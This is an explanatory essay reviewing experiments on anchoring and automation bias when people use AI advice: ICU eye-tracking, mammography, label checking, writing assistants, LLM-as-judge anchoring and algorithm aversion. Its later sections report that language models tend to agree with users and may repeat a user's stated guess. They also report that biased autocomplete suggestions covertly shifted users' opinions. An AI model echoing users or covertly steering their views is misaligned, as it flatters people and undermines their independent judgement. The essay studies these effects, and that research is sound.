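Eye tracking can show part of what Gaube and colleagues had to guess at. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while they treated a mannequin in a simulated ward. In each of six sepsis scenarios, the doctor examined the mannequin, read its chart and vital signs, and chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses, and the doctor could keep or change the prescription.

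The researchers had invented the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were deliberately extreme overdoses or underdoses. Each came with four explanations:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- how changing the dose would affect the predicted risk of death
- the five patient features that mattered most to the AI
- the three past cases that had influenced it most

Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) against 704 when it was safe. They also rejected unsafe advice more often. But the extra attention went almost entirely to the recommendation. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, and the difference was not statistically significant.

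Nagendran and colleagues found no sign that the explanations helped doctors reject unsafe advice. This is weak evidence against explanations in general, partly because the sample was too small to detect a moderate difference. A bigger problem is that each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or dangerous, so even a careful doctor could not have used them to tell which it was.

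The doctors had also chosen their own doses before they saw the AI's, so an extreme recommendation would have stood out immediately. A plausible but wrong diagnosis would not stand out in the same way to a doctor who had not yet formed a view. Looking at the AI screen for longer doesn't show whether a doctor went back to the chart for evidence against the recommendation.

### What mammogram readers looked at

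Studies of mammogram reading come closer to measuring the search. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten experienced readers from the NHS breast screening programme. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with an AI that marked suspicious areas and scored them out of 100.

When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. They also made slightly fewer fixations, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. Unlike *Do as AI say*, this study includes a comparison without AI, so the fall in sensitivity is good evidence of harm. But the 6 per cent drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain that fall. The readers may have looked at many of the cancers and decided they were harmless because the AI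 hadn't marked them.

Wrong marks had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the healthy breasts that the AI had marked, up from 21 per cent without it. They may still have been following the AI, because it displayed any mark scoring 10 or more, and readers may have taken low scores to mean that an area was probably fine. In one healthy case reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of ten readers raised a false alarm on it without AI, and only two did with it.

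Trusting the AI was also more reasonable than it looks. Taib and colleagues had included so many AI errors in the set that the AI marked 26 of the 40 cancers (65 per cent) and 14 of the 20 healthy cases (70 per cent). Whether a case was marked was therefore almost worthless as evidence, though the scores may have been more useful. A reader who expected the AI to perform as it does in ordinary screening would reasonably have given an unmarked image far too much weight.

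When an AI is mostly right, people can get better results while searching less of the evidence. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at the areas with lesions (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and covered less of the breast (9.5 per cent instead of 11.1). They were also better at telling cancers from healthy cases, scoring 0.97 instead of 0.93 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

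AI marks don't always narrow the search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that three radiologists reached lung lesions faster when a box marked them, but then covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer per image. But the radiologists always read each image with the boxes first, so familiarity may have made them quicker the second time. The analysis also left out cases where the boxes were wrong.

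### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

In the studies so far, the doctors got no feedback. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would discover that an AI was wrong if they could see what happened to their patients.

The doctors read that they were treating a rare disease with a drug whose effectiveness was unproven. They then saw 60 fictitious patients in random order. An AI had labelled 30 of them as having high sensitivity to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. After the last patient, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

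The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment and AI label | Average number treated, out of 30 | Average number untreated | Average rating | Correct rating |
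|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, high sensitivity | 26.8 | 3.2 | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, low sensitivity | 16.7 | 13.3 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 23.5 | 6.5 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 11.0 | 19.0 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors gave the drug more often to patients labelled as highly sensitive and rated it more effective for them. In the first experiment, withholding an effective drug led to about 6.6 fewer recoveries among the 30 patients with the low label, compared with 1.6 fewer among those with the high label.

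The labels also affected what the doctors could learn. To find out whether a drug works, a doctor has to compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the first experiment, each doctor left an average of only three highly sensitive patients untreated, which gave almost no basis for comparison. The doctors had good reason to treat patients they believed would respond to the drug, but as a result they rarely saw the evidence that would have corrected them.

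The ratings for highly sensitive patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which was the recovery rate among treated patients. Doctors would give that rating if they ignored the untreated patients. But ignoring them can't be the whole explanation, because treated patients labeled as having low sensitivity recovered just as often, and the ratings for them were about 20 points lower.

Vinas and colleagues' conclusion that doctors struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI is too harsh for the effective drug. For a doctor who treated the average number of patients in each group, the difference between the two groups' measured effects would have a standard error of about 29 points. Her ratings differed by 18.5. If she started out believing the AI, 60 patients were too few to show her that it was wrong. The researchers didn't ask doctors what they expected before the first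 patient, so we can't tell how far their beliefs moved.

The ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. Across both groups, the results from a typical doctor's patients would have put the drug's effect within about 24 points of zero, yet the ratings averaged 57. However, earlier research had found that people overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway. Because the experiment had no group that saw no labels, only the 20-point gap in ratings between the labels can safely be attributed to the AI.

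### Selective search or deference

A doctor who accepts a wrong AI answer may have searched selectively for evidence, or she may have deferred to the AI. If she deferred, she may have accepted the answer without checking it, or checked it properly and then sided with the AI against her own reading. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart with three measurements.

| Measurement | Selective search | Deference without checking | Deference after a full check |
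|---|---|---|---|
| Where the doctor looks | More at features that fit the answer, less elsewhere | Less everywhere | The same places as without AI |
| Findings she can list afterwards | Mostly those that fit | Few | Those for and against |
| Her diagnosis if she then learns that the AI's answer was random and can't see the image again | Often still wrong | Little better than a guess | About as accurate as without AI |

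*The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* separates errors in which a person never looks at an abnormality from errors in which they look at it but don't recognise it. The second kind could come from biased interpretation or from deference to the AI, and eye movements alone can't show which.

*Do as AI say* included none of these measurements. Doctors felt less confident when they relied on inaccurate advice, which suggests that some noticed a problem and followed the advice anyway. But difficult images would also lower confidence and lead to more errors.

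Researchers can also ask people why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who changed a rating after seeing an AI's output gave a fairly even mix of reasons. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, some said they trusted it more than their own first judgement, and some gave other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. This is weak evidence that both processes occur, because people don't always know why they changed their minds.

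*Doctors vs. Algorithms* has the clearest record of a selective search, because each time doctors decided whether to treat a patient, they also chose what to observe. It is less clear whether this search caused the difference in ratings. In the second experiment, doctors who gave the drug to more of the patients with the low label also rated it higher for those patients (a correlation of 0.57), but they may have given it more often because they had come to believe it worked. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't prove causation, and that the doctors may have been right to follow the AI because they knew nothing about the disease.

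A further experiment could settle this by showing every doctor the same 60 patients, with half of each group already treated. If the difference in ratings disappeared, selective treatment would have caused it. If the difference remained, either the labels must have affected how doctors interpreted or remembered identical evidence, or doctors must have kept giving weight to the labels themselves.

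### Explanations as a remedy

An AI explanation that lists only the features supporting an answer could encourage selective search, because the doctor sees the confirming evidence and has to look for any contrary evidence herself. Explanations should also, in principle, make the AI's errors easier to catch, because a doctor who notices that an answer rests on something irrelevant can reject it.

The most favourable evidence comes from a study by Pesapane and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms on their own, then with an AI's suggested category, and then with the category and a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI. The researchers shifted 30 per cent of the AI's categories by one step. When the AI's answer came first, radiologists followed the altered category in 36.1 per cent of cases without heatmaps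 and 17.8 per cent with them. The heatmaps had a similar effect when radiologists had already given a correct answer of their own.

This is a large improvement, but the heatmaps always came in the last round, after the radiologists had worked with an AI that was often wrong, so some of them may have learned to trust it less. The altered categories may also have been unusually easy to catch. If the original AI produced the heatmaps, they reflected its real answer and might not have matched the false one shown, whereas a real error would produce a heatmap that fits it.

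Gaube's team studied chest X-rays again in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023). Marking the relevant area of the image raised the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine doctors by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists improved less, and their gain was not statistically significant. All of the advice was correct, however, and the same marks could also make doctors more willing to accept wrong advice.

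In their review of earlier work, Nagendran and colleagues describe a study in which advice influenced people without medical training more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no difference. The participants may have taken the presence of reasons as a sign that the advice was good. In another study the review cites, explanations didn't stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations about drugs for mental illness.

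A designer could instead leave out the AI's answer and show only a summary of the evidence. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested this for urgent medical decisions. Compared with no AI, summaries with a recommendation significantly improved diagnostic accuracy, but summaries alone did not. One explanation it offers is that a conflicting recommendation challenges a doctor's first idea, while a summary doesn't. A doctor given only a summary may read it selectively, looking for support for her own hypothesis instead of the AI's.

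### Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite means assuming that the leading answer is wrong and looking for evidence against it. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* recommends it for confirmation bias in particular, because it targets the uneven way people treat evidence for and against their hypothesis. The doctor with the breathless patient would ask herself what she would expect to see if the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia were wrong, then check the size of the heart.

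With the same made-up figures, the AI is right about 74 per cent of the time when it diagnoses pneumonia in a patient with shadows. If the doctor switches to heart failure whenever the heart is enlarged, she rejects 70 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones, and her accuracy rises modestly to 77 per cent.

Now suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time before she looks at the image. Among the same patients, its diagnosis is right about 92 per cent of the time. An enlarged heart lowers the odds of pneumonia only from 10.8 to 3.1, so she should keep the diagnosis. If she switches anyway, her accuracy falls to 79 per cent. Looking for contrary evidence helps only if she weighs it against how often the AI is right.

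The technique may work for reasons other than a better search for evidence. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two such reasons. People may split the difference between the two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and choose a middle answer. Either would make judgements look less biased even if people found no new evidence.

An AI could help by listing several possible diagnoses from the start. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* argues that this could reduce doctors' unwarranted certainty by reminding them of possibilities they should consider. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which combining an AI's explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made predictions of diabetes more accurate. Researchers would need to compare this combination with explanations alone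 to find out how much the reflection contributed.

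## Drafts and labels from language models, and models that repeat the user's guess

A language model (an AI system that produces text) can give people a draft to edit or a label to check, as well as a number or a diagnosis. Suppose the analyst's firm wants a two-page report on why its supplier is late, and a language model drafts it. When she disagrees with a forecast of nine weeks, typing a seven takes no longer than typing a nine. When she disagrees with the draft's second page, she has to write a new one. If that would take an hour and improve the report only slightly, she does well to leave the page alone, just as it can pay to stop adjusting a number early. (A draft doesn't always save time. Scientific American notes that many people find assessing and rewriting suggested text slower than writing from scratch.)

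The draft also sets the structure of the report. If the draft has sections on port delays and staff shortages, she will probably check those sections. She may not notice that it leaves out the supplier's debts, because nothing on the page reminds her of them.

In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), participants wrote film reviews with a system whose suggestions leaned positive or negative. Writers whose own opinion matched the lean did not notice it. One didn't realise that the system had suggested nothing negative about the film until the researchers mentioned the bias. These remarks come from interviews, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that people are least likely to spot an omission when they agree with the rest of the text.

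### Checking labels

Many organisations have an AI label documents and then pay people to check the labels. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of checking by having 2,784 online workers each compare ten greenhouse gas figures with tables from company reports. The researchers presented each figure as "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but they had prepared the figures themselves, with errors modelled on those that language models make.

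Some workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66. In a regression that adjusted for differences between workers, accuracy was the same for both groups.

The extra work therefore discouraged corrections without making the results worse. Perhaps some workers looked for the right figure and found that the AI had already given it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the labels and another correct them, which would remove the reason to avoid corrections. But, as with greater scepticism, more corrections could lower accuracy if the AI is usually right.

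A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers completed a survey about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, and they were more accurate overall. Among the 86 intensive care doctors described earlier, enthusiasm for AI did not predict how closely they followed it, but a modest relationship could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

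The choice of figures favoured sceptics, however. Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on the last seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong. A worker who rejected every figure would have scored 57 per cent, and one who accepted every figure 43 per cent. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, those scores would be 10 and 90 per cent. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that organisations should pick sceptics to check a reliable AI.

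Workers caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, they caught only 31 per cent. Someone who only checks that the AI's number appears in the table will miss these errors, just as a doctor who looks only for signs that fit a diagnosis can miss that it is wrong.

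Neither a bonus for the most accurate workers nor errors in the first three figures had a clear effect on later performance. The experiment had no group that worked without AI labels, so it can't show whether the labels made people less accurate.

### Writing assistants and attitudes

A writing assistant may influence what people think as well as what they write. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, that Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances*.

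In the first study, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could insert them by pressing tab. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. Afterwards, everyone rated their opinion on a five-point scale.

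People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list. The difference also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words, but this comparison is less reliable because people who refuse every suggestion may have held different opinions from the start.

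The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. The researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the AI again moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote without it did not change. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it right after, did not reduce the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

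Anchoring probably explains only part of this. The suggestions contained arguments, and someone who has never thought much about testing may reasonably come to favour it more after reading good arguments for it. But people who read the list also saw the AI's arguments and changed their views less, so writing with the suggestions seems to have added to the effect. People who wrote with them may have paid more attention to arguments that continued their own sentences.

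Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, but she mentioned three possibilities. People may have changed their stated opinion to match what they had written, inferred their opinion from what they had written, or thought of the AI's arguments more readily. The third is close to the selective accessibility account of anchoring, which later tests did not support. The first two depend on people's own writing, which plays no part in the usual anchoring experiment. The researchers measured opinions only over the short term, so the shift may not last.

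Longer suggestions may influence users more. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier work in which AI suggestions affected users' opinions, especially when the suggestions were a whole paragraph long.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he now turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, which is human-first order applied to text. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes using a model as a ghost-writer, which supplies the text, from using it as an editor, which helps with text the user has written. The *Science Advances* experiments didn't test whether writing first prevents the shift in opinions.

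### Numbers in a model's prompt

Numbers in a prompt can influence language models. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that scored 20 texts, including summaries, computer code and stories, from 0 to 5. Sometimes the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. At other times it also included a note with the attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4.

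| Model | Change in average score with the note | Change in share of texts passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for every model, although the fall for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. The three Llama models differed widely, and the effect did not shrink steadily with size, so these results are a poor basis for predicting how newer models behave.

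It is less clear that the models anchored on the number itself. The note lowered GPT-4.1's average score for one piece of creative writing from 5.00 to 4.36, but changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference, so the anchoring index was close to 0. The model may have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong with the text. For a summary about relativity, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the prior score, which is comparable to an anchoring index of 0.27.

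With the summary, telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the note removed this 0.27-point slope, but its average score was still 0.46 points lower than with the same instruction and no note. The drop was 0.63 points when it was told to reason step by step, and 0.43 points with neither instruction.

As with the altered COMPAS scores, these results don't show that the models gave the prior scores too much weight, because the models had no information indicating that the scores were random.

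Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 check labels on messages from a company's compliance system. On 222 messages that another model had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6 per cent of the time when it worked from scratch, but only 11.3 per cent when the note included the wrong label. For 219 other messages, the researchers made up a wrong label, and showing it cut accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent. A warning to disregard the note did work here, as accuracy was 74.4 per cent with or without the wrong label. A company that has one model check another's labels will therefore get a more independent check if it hides the first model's labels.

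The size of any measured effect depends heavily on the design of the test. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrated this with nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families. She combined them with three kinds of instruction, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment

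The anchoring index ranged from below 0, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. For people, it is typically about 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could therefore pick versions that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or movement away from the anchor, and each choice would look defensible. Vaccaro takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real.

We can learn little about the typical result from the extremes of 2,430 results, and some of the variation is probably legitimate, since a model that can already answer a factual question correctly should not move towards an anchor. Still, a single anchoring index for "language models" would mean very little. Kapetanovic and colleagues' results are more reliable than those of a single test because they cover 20 texts and four settings for how random the model's output is. But the researchers used only one format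 for the note, and another might have given different results.

### Stating a guess

If a number in the prompt can shift a model's answer, a user's stated guess may pull the answer toward it, and the answer may then seem to confirm the guess. Kapetanovic and colleagues presented their numbers as earlier reviews, so they did not test this directly. A model's answers may also reinforce what a user already thinks because language models agree with users too readily, as earlier research cited by Cheng and colleagues has found.

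Suppose the analyst gives a model the supplier's file and asks how many weeks late the delivery will be, and the model's answer is nine. In a separate conversation, she gives it the same file and question but adds that she expects a delay of about four weeks. If the model's answer moves 40 per cent (a made-up figure) of the way to her guess, it will be 9 − 0.4 × 5 = 7.

| | Without a stated guess | With a stated guess |
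|---|---|---|
| Her own estimate | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| The model's answer | 9 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Gap between them | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Her final estimate, with a weight of 0.6 on the answer | 7 weeks | 5.8 weeks |

Her final estimate is lower when she states her guess because the guess counts twice. It influences the model's answer, and she then averages that answer with her own view. If seven weeks is the best estimate, she could reach it in the second case only by adopting the model's answer outright. The smaller gap between her guess and the model's answer also gives her less reason to go back to the file.

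A model's agreement with a user's guess is weaker evidence that the guess is right if the model has seen it. Suppose a user only wants to know whether a delivery will be late. She is right 60 per cent of the time, the model is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the model agrees with her without knowing her guess, the odds that she is right are (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.2) = 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent.

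If the model repeats her stated guess half the time and otherwise answers independently, it will agree with her 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 60 per cent when she is wrong. Its agreement then gives odds of (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.6) = 2.25 that she is right, or a probability of about 69 per cent. Its disagreement is as informative as before, because it disagrees only when it answers independently.

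People seem unlikely to reconsider an answer once an AI agrees with it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot had participants judge whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then showed them an AI's answer. Participants changed their own answer in about 33 per cent of cases when the AI disagreed and 0.3 per cent when it agreed. Keeping an answer because the AI agrees is sensible if the AI answers independently, but not if it is partly repeating the user, as GPT-4 may have done when it saw doctors' diagnoses in the trial with clinicians.

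A guess can also improve a model's answer if it reflects information the model doesn't have. The analyst might expect a short delay because the supplier has just hired more staff. She can mention the hiring in her prompt and leave out her estimate of the delay.

To measure how far a model follows her guesses, she could state a guess of 4 weeks in some conversations and 14 weeks in others. If the answers average 7 and 11 weeks respectively, the anchoring index is (11 − 7) / (14 − 4) = 0.4. She would need several conversations with each guess, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

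### Whether access to a model reduces anchoring

A language model can also protect people from an anchor that comes from somewhere else. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults from the UK and the US (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). Each participant saw either 100 or 50,000, and read that the number was random. They said whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was above or below it, and then estimated the number of births. The correct answer is about 9,900.

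Some participants had no AI, some could consult Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some had to send it at least one message before answering. Others had to message a version that BIT had instructed to ask reflective questions instead of giving answers.

| Access to the AI | Difference in median estimates between the two anchors | Anchoring index | Share who finished the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23,600 | 0.47 | 94% |
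| Optional | 9,600 | 0.19 | 83% |
| Required | 800 | 0.02 | 70% |
| Required, with questions instead of answers | 19,600 | 0.39 | 65% |

(The differences come from BIT's regression table, and the indices divide them by 49,900. BIT's summary gives a difference of about 2,000 for people who had to use the ordinary version.)

The ordinary version greatly reduced anchoring, probably because it supplied the answer, while the version that prompted reflection made no clear difference. The AI saw the same random number as the participants but apparently gave much the same answer whatever the number was. That fits with a model having little reason to anchor on a fact it knows, although BIT's instructions also told it that the number was random. The analyst's question about her supplier has no answer that a model could recall.

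Uneven dropout makes these results less reliable. People who had to use the AI were much more likely to quit, and those who stayed may have been more patient or better at estimating. BIT calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about who left, some of the anchoring results could shrink substantially or reverse.

BIT then removed the AI and gave everyone two more problems, but neither tested anchoring. One tested the decoy effect, where adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. The AI had made this effect stronger in the first part of the survey, so there was no benefit to carry over. The other tested the sunk cost effect, where people stick with a choice because they have already paid for it. Requiring people to use the ordinary version of the AI had reduced this effect from 29 to 16 percentage points, but without it, BIT found no significant difference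 between the groups only minutes later.

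## How errors people see for themselves change their trust

An analyst who uses an AI system every week forms an impression of it from the forecasts she checks, and this affects how much weight she gives the next one. If the first few were badly wrong, she may still distrust the system after a long run of good ones. Psychologists call this a primacy effect, in which early information counts for more than equally informative later information. Some researchers describe it as anchoring on a first impression, although the anchor is then an opinion of the system rather than an answer to the question at hand.

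### Strengths first or weaknesses first

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, tested this with a tool that searched cooking videos. They asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff followed a list of rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapples. The students chose an action, an object and a location, and the tool sorted 30 videos into matches and non-matches. Students could also watch the videos themselves.

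The tool recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Four of the rules exposed its strengths and four exposed its weaknesses. The researchers had 57 students start with the rules that exposed strengths and 53 start with those that exposed weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations of the tool's results.

Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first gave fewer wrong answers about the rules, by about half a standard deviation going by the reported test statistics. But they also underestimated, by a similar margin, how accurately the tool recognised the things it was good at. Availability doesn't explain this underestimate, because these students had used the tool's strengths most recently and should have found them easiest to recall.

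Explanations did not significantly change either result. They made students more confident when predicting how the tool would classify an image, but their predictions were right only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Nourani and colleagues concluded that students who saw the strengths first relied on the tool too much. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The order had no significant effect on how many searches students ran per rule. Students who saw the strengths first also didn't reach the rules that needed the most checking until the end, when they may have been tired.

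Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first judged it less accurately but gave better answers, perhaps because half of the rules exposed those weaknesses. Underrating a tool that is nearly always right would be more likely to do harm, as greater scepticism does.

Earlier work suggests that first impressions matter only when people recognise errors. In one study that Nourani and colleagues describe, early errors lowered trust among people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust as they went along.

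### When early evidence should count for more

If a system's accuracy is fixed and its outputs are equally easy to check, the order of its right and wrong answers should not affect how much a person trusts it. Eight right answers and two wrong ones are the same evidence whether the wrong ones came first or last. If the system may have changed, the later answers should count for more.

Early evidence can still dominate, partly because people use it to interpret what comes later. Citing earlier research on automation, Liao and Sundar (2022) note in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* that existing trust affects which information people select and how they interpret it.

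Suppose 60 per cent of a system's wrong forecasts look strange, and so do 20 per cent of its right ones. A wrong forecast is then three times as likely to look strange as a right one. One analyst has had bad early experiences with the system and thinks it is right half the time. For her, the odds that a strange-looking forecast is wrong are 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. Her colleague has had good early experiences and thinks the system is right 90 per cent of the time. For him, the odds are 3 × 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent.

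Both are reasoning correctly so far. They go wrong if she then adds the forecast to her tally as an error and he adds it to his as a success, because each would be using a first impression to classify the evidence and then treating that classification as independent support for the impression.

People may also stop using a system before they have seen enough of it to judge how often it fails. Suppose a tool fails in 10 per cent of uses, and people give up on it if either of their first two uses fails. About 19 per cent of them will give up (1 − 0.9²), having seen it fail at least half the time. They miss the later successes that would have corrected their impression, while people whose first uses succeed keep using the tool and see its failures too. Giving up may still be sensible if another tool is nearly as good, because further trials take time and could do harm.

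### Larger tests of order

Larger experiments have found weaker effects. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues asked 713 people to correct an image classifier that did not actually exist. Participants saw blurred photos that each contained a face, with a box marking where the classifier had supposedly found it. They had six seconds to confirm or move the box.

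In the first experiment, 359 people saw 40 images, and the classifier's box was right on 60 per cent of them overall. For one group, the classifier's accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent halfway through. For another it fell from 80 to 40 per cent, and for a third it stayed at 60. Afterwards, the groups' average ratings of the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical, between 3.06 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale.

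The order of errors had a clear effect only when the classifier placed a wrong box on a hard image. In those cases, participants whose classifier became more accurate, and who therefore saw more errors early, followed it slightly less. Their final boxes covered 19 per cent of its wrong box on average, compared with 24 per cent in the other two groups. Perfectly placed boxes would have covered about 12.5 per cent on average, because half of the wrong boxes partly overlapped the face.

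Even this small effect may not reflect a lasting first impression. The group whose classifier improved saw 12 of its 16 wrong boxes in the first half, when the classifier was wrong more often than right. Their caution may have been a response to how it was performing at the time.

In the second experiment, 354 people used a classifier that was right 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then said they were updating it and showed everyone the same 40 new images, on which the classifier was right 60 per cent of the time. Average agreement with the classifier was now 63, 62 and 61 per cent in the three groups, with no significant difference. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations after an update, which would be sensible. But every group heard about an update, so the experiment can't show whether the announcement had this effect.

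Early errors also had no clear effect in the label-checking experiment by Beck and colleagues, who suggest that workers either already had firm views about AI or judged each figure on its own. Some workers may also have missed the early errors, and so had no bad impression to carry forward.

People can quickly check a box around a face or a number in a table. Searching 30 videos takes longer, so students may have had more reason to rely on their opinion of the tool. The effect on hard images in Pesenti and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, although differences between the studies could have other causes.

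### Choosing a forecaster after seeing it err

Some decisions require people to accept or reject an algorithm as a whole. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied this choice in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total.

In the first study, 361 people predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates, using details from their applications such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts and then saw the true results, a third saw the results alongside both their own forecasts and the model's, and a fourth skipped this stage.

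Participants then chose once whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

Across the five experiments, people who had seen the model's results were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. According to *[Link] Algorithm aversion*, a forum post that quotes the paper's discussion, the vast majority of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In one of the two forecasting tasks, the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. The result also held when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

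Participants who saw only the model's forecasts had some justification for losing confidence in it, because they learned about its errors but had no comparable record of their own. Participants who saw both the model's forecasts and their own had a weaker justification, because they could compare the two. Suppose a participant expects the model to be wrong by 5 percentiles on average and herself by 15, then finds that the true figures are 20 and 25. She should think less of the model than she did before, but she should still choose it because its average error is smaller than hers.

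Fifteen forecasts are a small sample, however. If the better forecaster comes closer to the truth 60 per cent of the time, and the model comes closer in nine cases out of 15, the results favour the model by (0.6 / 0.4)³, or about 3.4 to 1. A participant who started out very sure of her own ability could reasonably keep her own forecasts. But the small sample doesn't explain why seeing the model do better made people less likely to choose it than seeing nothing.

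Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who would forgive himself for choosing a slow route but stop trusting a satnav that did the same.

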